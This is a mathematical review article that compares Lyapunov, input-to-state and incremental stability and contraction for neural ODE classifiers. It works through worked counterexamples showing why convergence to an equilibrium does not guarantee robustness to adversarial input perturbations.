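# Lyapunov stability, input-to-state stability and incremental stability in robustness claims for neural ODEs

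## Neural ODE classifiers and the three stability properties

A neural ordinary differential equation, or neural ODE, is a neural network whose hidden state follows a learned differential equation. The state starts as a vector at time 0 and moves until a final time $T$, at a velocity that a trained function computes from the current state, instead of passing through a fixed number of layers as in a conventional network. The idea comes from residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to its input: $z_{k+1} = z_k + f(z_k)$. As the corrections get smaller and the number of layers grows, the sequence of states approaches a curve $z(t)$ that solves $\dot z = f(z)$, where the dot is the time derivative. Neural ODEs are therefore also called continuous-depth networks.

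Control engineers have studied the stability of differential equations for more than a century, and machine-learning researchers can apply their results to neural ODEs. Many papers describe using these results to defend image classifiers against malicious inputs. The researchers train the equation to be stable, then argue that small changes to the image will have little effect on the output. But "stable" has several meanings. It can mean that trajectories settle at an equilibrium, a state where the velocity is zero. It can also mean that a bounded disturbance causes a bounded response, or that any two trajectories approach each other. Which robustness claims are justified depends on which of these properties the classifier has.

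### The classifier and its flow map

Kang, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *Stable Neural ODE with Lyapunov-Stable Equilibrium Points for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks*, use a typical design with three parts. A feature extractor $h$, itself a neural network, turns the image $x$ into a vector $z(0)$. The differential equation carries $z(0)$ to $z(T)$. A linear layer $V$ then computes one score per class, and the predicted label is the class with the highest score:

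$$z(0) = h(x), \qquad \dot z = f(z) \ \text{ on } [0,T], \qquad s = V^\top z(T).$$

The flow map is the function that takes $z(0)$ to $z(T)$. It exists only if each starting state has exactly one trajectory. This holds if $f$ is Lipschitz, meaning that some constant $L$ satisfies $\|f(a)-f(b)\| \le L\|a-b\|$ for all states $a$ and $b$. *LyaNet* (Jimenez Rodriguez, Ames and Yue, 2022) assumes that $f$ is Lipschitz and notes that most neural networks consist of layers that meet this condition.

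Uniqueness also means that two different trajectories of the same equation never meet. Some early work on robust neural ODEs relied on this, but as Kang and colleagues point out, trajectories that start close together can still drift far apart without meeting. The Lipschitz constant alone allows the distance between them to grow by a factor of up to $e^{LT}$, which is about 148 for $L=5$ and $T=1$. Stability arguments aim to replace this growth with decay.

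### Two kinds of robustness claim

An adversarial perturbation $\epsilon$ is a change to the image, too small for a person to notice, that an attacker chooses to make the classifier mislabel it. Researchers measure its size in a norm, usually the Euclidean norm or the largest change to any single pixel value. Neural ODEs are not inherently immune. Kang and colleagues attacked an unmodified one with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the image slightly in the direction that raises the classifier's loss. The model's accuracy on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, fell from 87.0% to 7.8%.

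Calling a classifier robust may mean that its output changes little when the image $x$ is perturbed to $x+\epsilon$, so that $\|\tilde z(T) - z(T)\|$ is small, where $z$ and $\tilde z$ are the trajectories for the original and perturbed images. It may instead mean that the predicted label does not change.

A bound on the output change, combined with the classifier's margin, can guarantee that the label stays the same. Write $v_l$ for the column of $V$ that produces the score of class $l$. If the output moves by a distance $\Delta$, the margin of class $y$ over class $l$ shrinks by at most $\|v_y - v_l\|\,\Delta$. The label therefore stays $y$ if its margin over every other class exceeds the corresponding product. Kang and colleagues fix the columns of $V$ as unit vectors spread as far apart as possible. For ten classes, this makes every pairwise inner product $-1/9$ and every $\|v_y - v_l\|$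 about 1.49, so a margin of 3 over every other class guarantees the label for any output change smaller than about 2.

A proof that a perturbed input keeps its correct label need not bound the output change tightly, or at all. In *FI-ODE*, Huang, Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues (2022) work with states that are probability vectors, with one entry per class, and define the correct region for class $y$ as the set of states whose largest entry is the $y$-th. They then try to prove that trajectories stay in that region under perturbation. With two classes, a move from $(0.95, 0.05)$ to $(0.55, 0.45)$ changes the output a lot but keeps the label, while a much smaller move from $(0.51, 0.49)$ to $(0.49, 0.51)$ flips it. The robustness theorem of Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues also concludes that the perturbed input still gets the correct class.

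### Two places where the image can enter

Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues write the model in a more general form, in which the image $x$ appears twice:

$$\eta(0) = \phi(x), \qquad \dot\eta = f(\eta, x, t), \qquad \hat y = \psi(\eta).$$

Here $\eta$ is the hidden state, $\phi$ the input layer and $\psi$ the output layer. In the design of Kang and colleagues, the image only sets the initial state, and the hidden state then follows the same differential equation for every image. Huang and colleagues use the same initial state $\eta_0$ for every image, and the image $x$ enters only as a constant input to the vector field $f(\eta, x)$. Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues also fix the initial state, at zero, when they train their models. They call a model with $x$ inside the vector field a data-controlled neural ODE.

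Whether the image sets the initial state or enters the vector field changes which theorem applies. When the image sets the initial state, a perturbation moves the starting point from $h(x)$ to $h(x+\epsilon)$ and then stops acting, so the flow has the whole interval $[0,T]$ to shrink the displacement. The size of the initial displacement depends on the feature extractor, and the stability of the differential equation doesn't affect it. When the image enters the vector field, the two trajectories start at the same point but move with different velocities, $f(\eta,x)$ and $f(\eta,x+\epsilon)$, for as long as the equation runs. Because the perturbation acts throughout, the best one can hope for is that the gap between the trajectories levels off at a small value.

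A theorem about initial states is therefore silent on the second design unless someone adds an argument about disturbances.

### Stability of an equilibrium

The oldest definitions come from Aleksandr Lyapunov's work in the late nineteenth century. They describe how trajectories behave when they start near an equilibrium $z^*$, a state where $f(z^*) = 0$.

An equilibrium $z^*$ is *Lyapunov stable* if trajectories that start close to it stay close to it: for every $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a $\delta > 0$ such that $\|z(0)-z^*\| < \delta$ implies $\|z(t)-z^*\| < \varepsilon$ for all $t \ge 0$. *Asymptotic stability* also requires that $z(t) \to z^*$ as $t \to \infty$ from every starting state in some neighbourhood of $z^*$. The set of all starting states whose trajectories converge to $z^*$ is its *region of attraction*, or basin.

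Modern control theory states these properties with comparison functions, which put the epsilons and deltas into a single inequality. A function $\alpha$ from $[0,\infty)$ to $[0,\infty)$ belongs to class $\mathcal K$ if it is continuous and strictly increasing with $\alpha(0)=0$; if it also grows without limit, it belongs to class $\mathcal K_\infty$. A function $\beta(r,t)$ belongs to class $\mathcal{KL}$ if it is continuous, is of class $\mathcal K$ in $r$ at each fixed $t$, and falls to zero as $t \to \infty$ at each fixed $r$. Read $r$ as a starting distance and $t$ as elapsed time. Asymptotic stability then becomes

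$$\|z(t) - z^*\| \le \beta(\|z(0)-z^*\|,\, t).$$

Sontag (2021), in *The ISS Philosophy as a Unifying Framework for Stability-Like Behavior*, explains that the same inequality limits the overshoot at $t=0$, meaning how far a trajectory can stray before it settles, and forces convergence for large $t$. If it holds from every starting state, the equilibrium is globally asymptotically stable. A system with two equilibria cannot have that property, because a trajectory that starts at one never reaches the other.

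*Exponential stability* is the special case $\beta(r,t) = K r e^{-\lambda t}$, with constants $K \ge 1$ and $\lambda > 0$. It is strictly stronger than asymptotic stability. For example, the solutions of $\dot x = -x^3$ satisfy $|x(t)| = |x(0)|/\sqrt{1+2x(0)^2t}$, which goes to zero more slowly than any decaying exponential. The difference matters here because a classifier reads its state at a finite time $T$, and the constants $K$ and $\lambda$ give a bound at $T$ that convergence as $t\to\infty$ alone does not.

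All of these definitions compare a trajectory with an equilibrium. A second trajectory appears nowhere in them.

The neural ODE literature sometimes uses stability terms in nonstandard ways that can confuse readers. Kang and colleagues call an equilibrium "Lyapunov-stable" when every eigenvalue of the Jacobian there (the matrix of partial derivatives of $f$) has a negative real part. That is a test for local exponential stability, which is considerably stronger than Lyapunov stability in the textbook sense. Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues define exponential stability by requiring $V(\eta(t)) \le V(\eta(0))\,e^{-\kappa t}$, where $V$ is the classification loss for the correct label. This definition still compares one trajectory with a target, but it uses $V$ instead of a distance.

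### Input-to-state stability

Eduardo Sontag introduced input-to-state stability (ISS) in 1989 for systems $\dot z = f(z,u)$ that receive an input signal $u(t)$ from outside. Put the equilibrium of the undisturbed system at the origin, so that $f(0,0)=0$. The system is ISS if there are a $\beta$ of class $\mathcal{KL}$ and a $\gamma$ of class $\mathcal K_\infty$ such that, for every initial state and every bounded input,

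$$\|z(t)\| \le \beta(\|z(0)\|,\, t) + \gamma(\|u\|_\infty),$$

where $\|u\|_\infty$ is the largest size that the input reaches. The first term carries the memory of the initial state and fades. The second stays, and its function $\gamma$, called the gain, converts the size of the input into the size of the eventual response. With $u = 0$ the inequality reduces to global asymptotic stability. Sontag presents the notion as a merger of two traditions, Lyapunov's theory of equilibria and the theory of input–output operators that George Zames and others developed from the 1960s.

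The ISS inequality, too, bounds a distance to an equilibrium. It limits how far one disturbed trajectory can end up from the origin, which is different from the gap between the trajectories for $x$ and $x+\epsilon$. This distinction matters even when the image enters through the vector field, a setting to which ISS seems well suited because a constant image is a constant input signal.

### Incremental stability

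Incremental stability puts that gap on the left-hand side. Let $C$ be a set of states that no trajectory leaves. The system is incrementally stable on $C$ if some $\beta$ of class $\mathcal{KL}$ satisfies

$$\|z_1(t) - z_2(t)\| \le \beta(\|z_1(0) - z_2(0)\|,\, t)$$

for any two trajectories $z_1$ and $z_2$ that start in $C$. Zamani and Tabuada (2010), in *Backstepping Design for Incremental Stability*, draw the contrast in just these terms: ordinary stability is about trajectories and an equilibrium or one particular trajectory, incremental stability about arbitrary pairs of trajectories. They credit the modern definition to David Angeli, who stated it in 2002 in the language of comparison functions. The idea itself is older. Tran, Rüffer and Kellett (2016), in *Convergence Properties for Discrete-time Nonlinear Systems*, trace it to German work on forced oscillators by Trefftz and Reissig,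 and to Yoshizawa's later theory of what was then "extreme stability".

Usage varies slightly. Forni and Sepulchre (2012), in *A differential Lyapunov framework for contraction analysis*, use "incremental stability" alone for a bound $\alpha(\|z_1(0)-z_2(0)\|)$ that need not shrink with time, and add "asymptotic" when the distance between the trajectories goes to zero. Most authors, including Angeli, build the decay into the definition, as the inequality above does. Forni and Sepulchre also show that the incremental definitions reduce to the classical ones when one of the two trajectories is an equilibrium.

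Incremental stability does not require an equilibrium. *Convergent systems vs. incremental stability* (Rüffer, van de Wouw and Mueller, 2013) gives the example $\dot x = t - x$, where every solution tends to infinity but the gap between any two solutions shrinks like $e^{-t}$.

For a classifier whose image sets the initial state, the inequality at time $T$ is an output claim with nothing left to fill in except the feature extractor:

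$$\|\tilde z(T) - z(T)\| \le \beta(\|h(x+\epsilon)-h(x)\|,\, T).$$

The set $C$ can contain at most one equilibrium, because trajectories at two different equilibria never approach each other. A model of this design that gives each class its own equilibrium can therefore be incrementally stable around each one, but not across the whole state space. Models with the image in the vector field avoid this conflict, because each image has its own differential equation, which may have its own equilibrium.

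Those models need the version with inputs, *incremental ISS*, also due to Angeli. Here $z_1$ runs under an input $u_1$ and $z_2$ under an input $u_2$:

$$\|z_1(t) - z_2(t)\| \le \beta(\|z_1(0) - z_2(0)\|,\, t) + \gamma(\|u_1 - u_2\|_\infty).$$

If both initial states are $\eta_0$, the first term vanishes. With $u_1 = x$ and $u_2 = x+\epsilon$, the remaining term, $\gamma(\|\epsilon\|)$, bounds the output change directly in terms of the image perturbation. Incremental ISS is more demanding than ordinary ISS. Zamani, van de Wouw and Majumdar (2012), in *Backstepping Controller Synthesis and Characterizations of Incremental Stability*, note that it implies ordinary ISS when the origin is an equilibrium of the system without input.

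### Contraction

Checking every pair of trajectories sounds hopeless. Winfried Lohmiller and Jean-Jacques Slotine made it manageable in 1998 with contraction analysis, which replaces pairs of trajectories by a condition on the Jacobian $J = \partial f/\partial z$ at single states. An infinitesimally small displacement $\delta z$ between two neighbouring trajectories evolves as $\dot{\delta z} = J\,\delta z$. Suppose there are a rate $\lambda > 0$ and a symmetric positive definite matrix $M(z)$, called a metric, such that at every state

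$$J^\top M + \dot M + M J \preceq -2\lambda M,$$

where $\preceq$ means that the right side minus the left side has no negative eigenvalues, and $\dot M$ is the rate at which $M$ changes along the trajectory. Then the squared length $\delta z^\top M\,\delta z$ of every small displacement decays at least as fast as $e^{-2\lambda t}$. To get from small displacements to large ones, join two starting states by a straight line and let every point on it flow. Each little piece of the line shrinks, so the whole curve does, and its length is never less than the distance between its ends.

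Jouffroy and Fossen (2010), in *A Tutorial on Incremental Stability Analysis using Contraction Theory*, carry out this argument and arrive at

$$\|z_1(t) - z_2(t)\| \le K e^{-\lambda t}\, \|z_1(0) - z_2(0)\|, \qquad K = \sigma_{\max}/\sigma_{\min},$$

where $\sigma_{\min}^2$ and $\sigma_{\max}^2$ are lower and upper bounds on the eigenvalues of $M$. They also give the converse, so contraction and incremental stability at an exponential rate are one property under two names. The comparison is trajectory with trajectory throughout.

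The robustness guarantee also depends on the constant $K$, which tends to get too little attention. If a system contracts at rate 1 in a metric with $K = 10$, the output change at $T = 1$ is only guaranteed to be at most $10e^{-1} \approx 3.7$ times the initial displacement. This is a rather poor robustness certificate, even though the system provably contracts. The simplest case is $M = I$, the identity matrix, where $K = 1$ and distances shrink from the start. The contraction condition then involves only the largest eigenvalue of the symmetric part of $J$, known as the logarithmic norm.

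### One example where everything agrees

The equation $\dot x = -x$ on the real line has all of these properties. Its solutions are $x(t) = e^{-t}x(0)$. The distance to the equilibrium at zero is $e^{-t}|x(0)|$, so zero is Lyapunov stable, asymptotically stable and exponentially stable with $K = \lambda = 1$, and its region of attraction is the whole line. The distance between two solutions is $e^{-t}|x_1(0)-x_2(0)|$, so the system is also incrementally stable. The Jacobian is $-1$ everywhere, so the system contracts at rate 1 with $M=1$.

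Now add an input, $\dot x = -x + u$. Solving the equation gives

$$|x(t)| \le e^{-t}|x(0)| + (1-e^{-t})\,\|u\|_\infty,$$

which is ISS with gain $\gamma(r) = r$. Subtract two solutions with inputs $u_1$ and $u_2$, and the difference obeys the same equation with input $u_1-u_2$. The same bound therefore holds for differences, and that is incremental ISS. If $u$ is a constant, one-pixel "image" and the state starts at zero, a perturbation $\epsilon$ moves the output by exactly $(1-e^{-T})\epsilon$. Running the equation for longer makes this worse, not better, up to the limit $\epsilon$. If the pixel is the initial state instead, the output moves by $e^{-T}\epsilon$, and longer is better.

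The properties agree because the system is linear. The difference of two solutions of $\dot z = Az$ is itself a solution, so any statement about the distance to the origin also applies to the distance between trajectories. If every eigenvalue of $A$ has a negative real part, all of the properties hold, with or without inputs. Linear systems therefore give students no reason to distinguish the definitions.

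A trained network is not linear, so in general $f(z_1) - f(z_2)$ is not $f(z_1 - z_2)$. The subtraction argument therefore fails, and the three properties are no longer equivalent. Sontag's example $\dot x = -x + (x^2+1)u$ is stable without input but not ISS. With $u=0$ it becomes $\dot x = -x$, which is globally exponentially stable. With the constant input $u=1$ it becomes $\dot x = x^2 - x + 1$, and the trajectory that starts at zero reaches infinity before $t = 2.5$. Even an input that decays to zero can produce an unbounded trajectory. Under $u(t) = 1/\sqrt{2t+2}$, the trajectory that starts at $\sqrt 2$ is $x(t) = \sqrt{2t+2}$, which grows without bound.

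## Counterexamples: convergence to an equilibrium without small output changes

A nonlinear system can have an equilibrium that attracts every trajectory and still magnify small differences between inputs. How much a system magnifies them depends on how many equilibria it has, whether its states stay in a bounded region, and how soon the classifier reads its output. In all the examples below, the input only sets the initial state, which makes stability easier to argue for than in the other design.

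### One attractor per class

Suppose a classifier's state is a single number $x$ that follows $\dot x = x - x^3$ until time $T$, and its label is the sign of $x(T)$. The equilibria are $-1$, $0$ and $1$. The Jacobian $1-3x^2$ equals $-2$ at $\pm 1$ and $+1$ at $0$, so $\pm 1$ are exponentially stable and $0$ is unstable. Trajectories converge to $1$ from every positive initial state and to $-1$ from every negative one. Several published defences are designed to give each class a separate attractor in this way.

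The equation has an exact solution. Substituting $w = 1/x^2$ turns it into the linear equation $\dot w = 2 - 2w$, so $w(T) = 1 + (w(0)-1)e^{-2T}$. In terms of $x$,

$$x(T) = \frac{x_0 e^{T}}{\sqrt{1 + x_0^2\,(e^{2T}-1)}}, \qquad \frac{\partial x(T)}{\partial x_0} = \frac{e^{T}}{\left(1 + x_0^2\,(e^{2T}-1)\right)^{3/2}}.$$

The derivative is the sensitivity: the factor by which the flow multiplies a very small change to the input. At $T=5$ it varies enormously.

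| Input $x_0$ | Output $x(5)$ | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 148 |
| 0.01 | 0.83 | 26 |
| 0.1 | 0.998 | 0.045 |
| 0.5 | 0.9999 | 0.0004 |

The inputs $+0.01$ and $-0.01$ are 0.02 apart and end near $+0.83$ and $-0.83$, about 83 times as far apart. The flow magnifies small changes to any input within about 0.035 of zero and shrinks them elsewhere. Running the equation for longer narrows the sensitive zone but increases the sensitivity at zero, which is exactly $e^T$, or about 22,000 at $T=10$.

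The formula gives $x(T)$ the same sign as $x_0$ for every $T$, so the flow never moves the decision boundary, the point where the label changes. The classifier therefore returns the sign of the input, and an attacker has to move $x_0$ by just over $|x_0|$ to flip the label, with or without the differential equation. However, the flow does change how confident the output looks. For example, an input of 0.01 produces an output of 0.83. A designer who assumed that stability keeps the sensitivity at or below 1 would conclude that the label is safe against input perturbations up to 0.83, when the true limit is 0.01.

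Incremental stability fails here because a region where it holds can contain at most one equilibrium. Two equilibria $z_1^*$ and $z_2^*$ stay the same distance apart, but incremental stability would bound that distance by $\beta(\|z_1^* - z_2^*\|,\, t)$, which goes to zero. Similarly, the tutorial *Compound matrices in systems and control theory* (2022) states that a system with more than one equilibrium does not contract in any norm. Neural networks can have many equilibria. *Contraction and k-contraction in Lurie systems with applications to networked systems* (2022) cites conditions under which a Hopfield network, a recurrent network whose neurons continuously influence one another, has $3^n$ equilibria for $n$ neurons.

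Control theorists use a weaker property for such systems, called 2-contraction, which requires small areas rather than distances to shrink. It allows several equilibria, and every bounded trajectory of a time-invariant 2-contracting system still converges to one of them. *A sufficient condition for 2-contraction of a feedback interconnection* (2024) recommends it for designing systems with several stable states. However, 2-contraction alone does not guarantee robustness. If we add a second coordinate with $\dot y = -3y$ to the example above, the Jacobian's trace becomes $-2-3x^2$, so all areas shrink at least as fast as $e^{-2t}$, but the sensitivity at the origin is still 148 at $T=5$. The areas shrink because they get thinner in $y$ faster than they stretch in $x$.

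Input changes shrink close to an attractor. A trajectory that starts in the region $x \ge 0.8$ stays there, and the Jacobian in that region is at most $-0.92$, so by $T=5$ the distance between any two such trajectories has fallen to about 1% of its initial value or less. But the region of attraction is larger than the region of contraction. Between 0 and $1/\sqrt 3 \approx 0.58$ the Jacobian is positive, so neighbouring trajectories separate there even though both are heading for $+1$. A small change to $x_0 = 0.1$ grows 2.5-fold by $T=1$ and only later shrinks to 0.045 times its initial size, the value in the table. Knowing which basin an input lies in is therefore not enough to bound its output change at a given time.

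Trained networks show a similar pattern. In *Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs*, Kuehn and Wöhrer (2026) measured sensitivity with the largest finite-time Lyapunov exponent, $\frac1T \ln \|D\Phi_T(x_0)\|$, where $D\Phi_T$ is the derivative of the flow map. For the example above, the exponent at $T=5$ is exactly 1 at $x_0 = 0$ and about $-1.6$ at $x_0=0.5$. They trained two neural ODEs with $T=10$ to separate two interleaved half-moons of points in the plane. One model used a single vector field throughout and the other used five in succession. In both, the exponent was high along a ridge that followed the decision boundary, though not exactly, because the exponent leaves out the final linear layer, which also affects the label.

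This is expected when the flow pushes the two classes in opposite directions. Kuehn and Wöhrer did not design an attractor for each class into their models, so a sensitive boundary can appear without designed attractors. They also have good reason to read the state at a finite time. Two inputs can lie on the same trajectory, one further along than the other, and get different labels at time $T$, even though their limits as $t\to\infty$ would be identical.

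They also added a penalty on large exponents to the training loss. When the penalty covered the whole interval, the exponents fell almost equally everywhere, but the final layer rescaled the output and the predictions hardly changed. Making the flow less sensitive does little for robustness if the margin shrinks along with the perturbation. When they penalised only the first fifth of the interval, the ridge near the origin disappeared and the band of low-confidence inputs widened, while accuracy held up.

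A contracting neural ODE can still classify inputs even though all its trajectories converge to one equilibrium. Zakwan, Xu and Ferrari Trecate (2025), in *Robust Convolution Neural ODEs via Contractivity-promoting regularization*, acknowledge that this convergence may limit what a model can represent, but they note that the classifier reads the state at a finite $T$, before the trajectories have merged. For instance, $\dot x = -x$ takes $\pm 0.01$ to about $\pm 0.0037$ at $T=1$, and the sign is still correct. However, this linear flow shrinks the distance between the classes by the same factor as any perturbation, so it does not make the labels more robust.

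### A single equilibrium and unbounded states

If every trajectory converges to a single equilibrium, there is no boundary between basins, and any two trajectories eventually approach each other. The system may still not be incrementally stable, as Rüffer and colleagues showed by constructing a spiral.

In the journal article, the trajectories spiral towards a point that itself moves around a circle. A conference version by Rüffer, van de Wouw and Mueller, in *From convergent dynamics to incremental stability*, puts an equilibrium at the origin instead, which makes the example easier to follow. In polar coordinates, with $r$ the distance to the origin and $\varphi$ the angle, the equations outside the unit disc are

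$$\dot r = -r, \qquad \dot\varphi = r^2.$$

Every trajectory moves inwards at the same relative rate, but those further out rotate much faster. Inside the disc the inward motion is slower, $\dot r = -r^3$, and the origin still attracts everything. The quadratic Lyapunov function $V = r^2/2$ decreases along every trajectory except the one that stays at the origin, which proves global asymptotic stability. Outside the disc the solutions are

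$$r(t) = r_0 e^{-t}, \qquad \varphi(t) = \varphi_0 + \tfrac12 r_0^2\,(1-e^{-2t}).$$

Now start two trajectories on the positive horizontal axis, at distances $\sqrt R$ and $\sqrt{R+M}$ from the origin, with $M = 2\pi e/(e-1) \approx 9.94$. At $t = 1/2$ their angles differ by $\frac{M}{2}(1-1/e)$, which is exactly $\pi$. They are then on opposite sides of the origin, so the distance between them is the sum of their radii:

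$$\frac{\sqrt{R+M} + \sqrt R}{\sqrt e}.$$

For $R = 100$, an initial gap of 0.49 grows to 12.4 in half a unit of time. For $R = 10{,}000$, a gap of 0.05 grows to 121 in the same time, a more than 2,400-fold increase. The initial gap is never more than $\sqrt M \approx 3.15$, so incremental stability would require a fixed function $\beta$ for which $\beta(\sqrt M, 1/2)$ exceeds the final gap for every $R$. No such function exists, because the final gap grows without limit as $R$ increases.

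Even exponential stability of the equilibrium does not guarantee small output changes. If $\dot r = -r$ inside the unit disc as well, the distance to the origin is exactly $e^{-t}$ times its initial value from every start, so the origin is exponentially stable with $K = \lambda = 1$. The two trajectories above do not enter the disc before $t=1/2$, so every number in the example stays the same.

A similar effect appears in discrete time, which matters because a computer runs a neural ODE as a sequence of steps. In the example that Tran and colleagues adapted from the spiral, each step halves the state's distance to a moving target and rotates the state around the target by an angle equal to the distance before the step. Two states at distances $M$ and $M+\pi$ from the target, in the same direction, are $M + \pi/2$ apart after one step. If $M=100$, one step, or layer, increases the gap between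 the states from 3.1 to about 102, even though it halves each state's distance to the target.

In a milder example by Rüffer and colleagues, the distance between trajectories never grows. Let $\dot x = -x$ for $|x| \le 1$, and let $x$ move towards zero at constant speed 1 for $|x| > 1$. Zero attracts every trajectory, but two that start at 100 and 101 are still exactly 1 apart at $T=5$, so a classifier applied at that time receives the full perturbation.

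### A single equilibrium and bounded states

The spiral produces arbitrarily large separations only because the trajectories can start arbitrarily far out. With image data they cannot, because pixel values have a fixed range and a continuous feature extractor maps a bounded set of images to a bounded set of initial states.

Rüffer and colleagues prove that uniform convergence does imply incremental stability on a compact (closed and bounded) set $X$ that no trajectory leaves (Theorem 8). A system is uniformly convergent on $X$ if one bounded solution, which may be an equilibrium, attracts all the others at a rate given by some $\beta$ of class $\mathcal{KL}$.

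The proof combines two bounds on the distance between two trajectories that start $\delta$ apart. Let $d$ be the diameter of $X$. Each trajectory is within $\beta(d,t)$ of the attracting solution, so by the triangle inequality they are within $2\beta(d,t)$ of each other. This bound goes to zero with time but takes no account of how close together they started. The other bound comes from Grönwall's inequality, a standard lemma on growth rates. For a time-invariant system with Lipschitz constant $L$ on $X$, it limits the distance to $e^{Lt}\delta$, which is small for small $\delta$ but grows with time. Both hold, so

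$$\|z_1(t) - z_2(t)\| \le \min\{\, e^{Lt}\delta,\; 2\beta(d,t) \,\}.$$

The right-hand side goes to zero as $\delta \to 0$ for any fixed $t$, and as $t \to \infty$ for any fixed $\delta$. These limits are enough to guarantee that some class $\mathcal{KL}$ function bounds it from above.

This bound is a very weak robustness guarantee. With $L = 5$, $d = 20$ and convergence to the equilibrium at $K = \lambda = 1$, the bound for two trajectories that start 0.01 apart rises to about 10 at $t \approx 1.4$, a thousand times the initial distance, and does not fall back to 0.01 until $t \approx 8.3$. Halving the peak requires an initial distance 64 times smaller. At $T = 1$, the smaller of the two terms is $e^{5}\delta \approx 148\,\delta$, which is the bound that Lipschitz continuity alone gives, so convergence to the equilibrium does not improve it.

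Real systems sometimes behave better on bounded sets than the proof suggests, but the spiral can still amplify small differences considerably. Two trajectories that start near radius $r_0$, a small radial distance apart, drift apart in angle. At time $t$, the resulting separation is about $r_0^2\,e^{-t}(1-e^{-2t})$ times the initial one. This factor peaks at about $0.385\,r_0^2$, at $t \approx 0.55$. A 28 by 28 grey-scale image with pixel values between 0 and 1 can be up to $\sqrt{784} = 28$ away from an all-black image. At that radius, the spiral amplifies small differences about 300-fold.

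The proof's own constants are far worse. The spiral's Lipschitz constant $L$ on the disc of radius 28 is about 2,350, so at $t = 0.55$ the factor $e^{Lt}$ exceeds $10^{500}$. Unless the initial difference is small enough to offset this factor, only the diameter-based part of the bound is useful.

In the system $\dot x = x - x^3$, the theorem holds on any interval $[c, 2]$ with $0 < c < 1$, because every trajectory that starts in the interval stays in it and converges to $+1$. The worst amplification over all times is about $0.385/c$ for small $c$, or about 38 for $c = 0.01$, and it grows without limit as $c$ approaches the decision boundary at 0. The system is therefore incrementally stable on each of these intervals, but its robustness varies widely between them.

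### Growth before decay

Even a linear system, for which all the stability properties hold together, can magnify a perturbation considerably before it shrinks it. Consider

$$\dot z = Az, \qquad A = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 100 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad e^{At} = e^{-t}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 100t \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Both eigenvalues are $-1$, but an offset of size 1 in the second coordinate grows to $e^{-1}(100, 1)$ at $t=1$, which has length 36.8. The offset is almost at its largest at that time, so $T=1$ is nearly the worst time for a classifier to read its output. The offset decays afterwards, but stays above its initial size until $t \approx 6.5$.

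The eigenvalues stay at $-1$ whatever number replaces 100, so they don't show that differences can grow. The matrix also satisfies the condition that Kang and colleagues use to define a Lyapunov-stable equilibrium. The logarithmic norm, which is the largest eigenvalue of the symmetric part of $A$, does show the growth. The symmetric part has diagonal entries $-1$ and off-diagonal entries 50, so the logarithmic norm is 49, and some differences initially grow at that rate. In *Improving the robustness of neural ODEs with minimal weight perturbation*, De Marinis, Guglielmi and Sicilia (2025) present a training method that looks for the smallest change to the weight matrices that sufficiently limits the logarithmic norm. Replacing 100 with any positive number below 2 would make the logarithmic norm negative, and all distances would then shrink from the start.

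A large logarithmic norm, however, indicates fast initial growth and is a poor guide to the size of the eventual peak. Assuming growth at rate 49 throughout gives a bound of $e^{49}$, or about $2\times10^{21}$, at $t=1$, while the true worst case is 37. A metric that weights the second coordinate 100 times as heavily as the first gives a much better estimate. The system contracts at rate $1/2$ in this metric, and converting back to ordinary distances introduces the constant $K = 100$, which gives a factor of at most $100e^{-1/2} \approx 61$ at $t=1$. The system can be both contracting and sensitive because $K$ is large.

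### Zakwan and colleagues' objection to asymptotic stability

Zakwan and colleagues use the spiral to criticise earlier work on neural ODEs. In Remark 1, they argue that asymptotic stability "might not be appropriate for promoting robustness" because the trajectories of a convergent system eventually meet but can be arbitrarily far apart after a finite time. They cite Rüffer and colleagues for this, and recommend contraction instead.

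They cite the work they are criticising only by its reference number, 21, which is *Stable Neural Flows* by Massaroli, Poli and colleagues (2020). They do not mention the defences by Kang and colleagues (entry 19) or Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues (entry 20) in the remark.

Massaroli and colleagues build a neural ODE whose state moves downhill on a learned energy function, $\dot x = -\partial_x \varepsilon(u, x)$, where $u$ is the input. They write in the abstract that the resulting asymptotic stability leads to "robustness against input perturbations". They prove only that isolated energy minima with positive curvature are locally asymptotically stable, each with its own basin of attraction. Their experiments fit the function $y=-u$ and classify points in the plane, without perturbing any inputs. Zakwan and colleagues are right that neither the theory nor the experiments support the robustness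 claim.

For the basic model, $\dot x = x - x^3$ is a better counterexample than the spiral. It is a stable neural flow except that it uses no network, and its energy is $\varepsilon(x) = (x^2-1)^2/4$. The minima at $\pm 1$ satisfy the conditions of the stability proposition, yet the flow's sensitivity at zero is 148 at $T=5$. The spiral does not fit the basic model because a system that moves straight downhill has a symmetric Jacobian and so cannot rotate. Also, a convergent system in the sense of Rüffer and colleagues has a single attracting solution, whereas an energy function can have many minima. If the energy also depends on the input, a perturbation changes the differential equation too, and stability of the minima does not bound that effect either.

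The spiral does apply to one of the variants that Massaroli and colleagues propose. They allow $\dot x = A(x)\,\partial_x\varepsilon$ for any matrix $A(x)$ such that $A + A^\top$ is negative definite, which permits rotation on the way down. Take $\varepsilon = \|x\|^2/2$ and

$$A(x) = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & -\|x\|^2 \\ \|x\|^2 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Then $A + A^\top = -2I$, as required, and the equation is the exponentially stable version of the spiral.

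Massaroli and colleagues noticed part of the finite-time problem. They point out that nothing guarantees the state is near a minimum when integration ends, and suggest adding a term to the training loss that penalises the final velocity. This brings each trajectory closer to rest, but two trajectories can still come to rest at different minima.

Contraction, as Zakwan and colleagues define it, avoids all of these problems because they fix the constant in the exponential bound at 1, so distances shrink from the start for every pair of initial states. The more common definition allows a larger constant and would include the matrix with the 37-fold growth. But the models that Zakwan and colleagues trained might not meet the stricter definition. In their experiments, they added a penalty to the training loss that pushes the convolution filters towards a sufficient condition for contraction but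 does not guarantee that the filters satisfy it.

Theorem 8 means that "arbitrarily large" is too strong for bounded image data when the system has one attracting equilibrium. Rüffer and colleagues make the same point about their own example, where a compact set bounds the starting radius and therefore the separation. The concern still matters in practice, because a 300-fold amplification at the scale of a small image would defeat most defences, and the theorem gives no constant that would rule it out.

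Restricting the data to a bounded set does not make a system with several equilibria incrementally stable. The interval $[-2,2]$ is compact and no trajectory of $\dot x = x - x^3$ leaves it, but the system is not convergent there, so Theorem 8 does not apply. The inputs $+0.01$ and $-0.01$ end up at opposite attractors.

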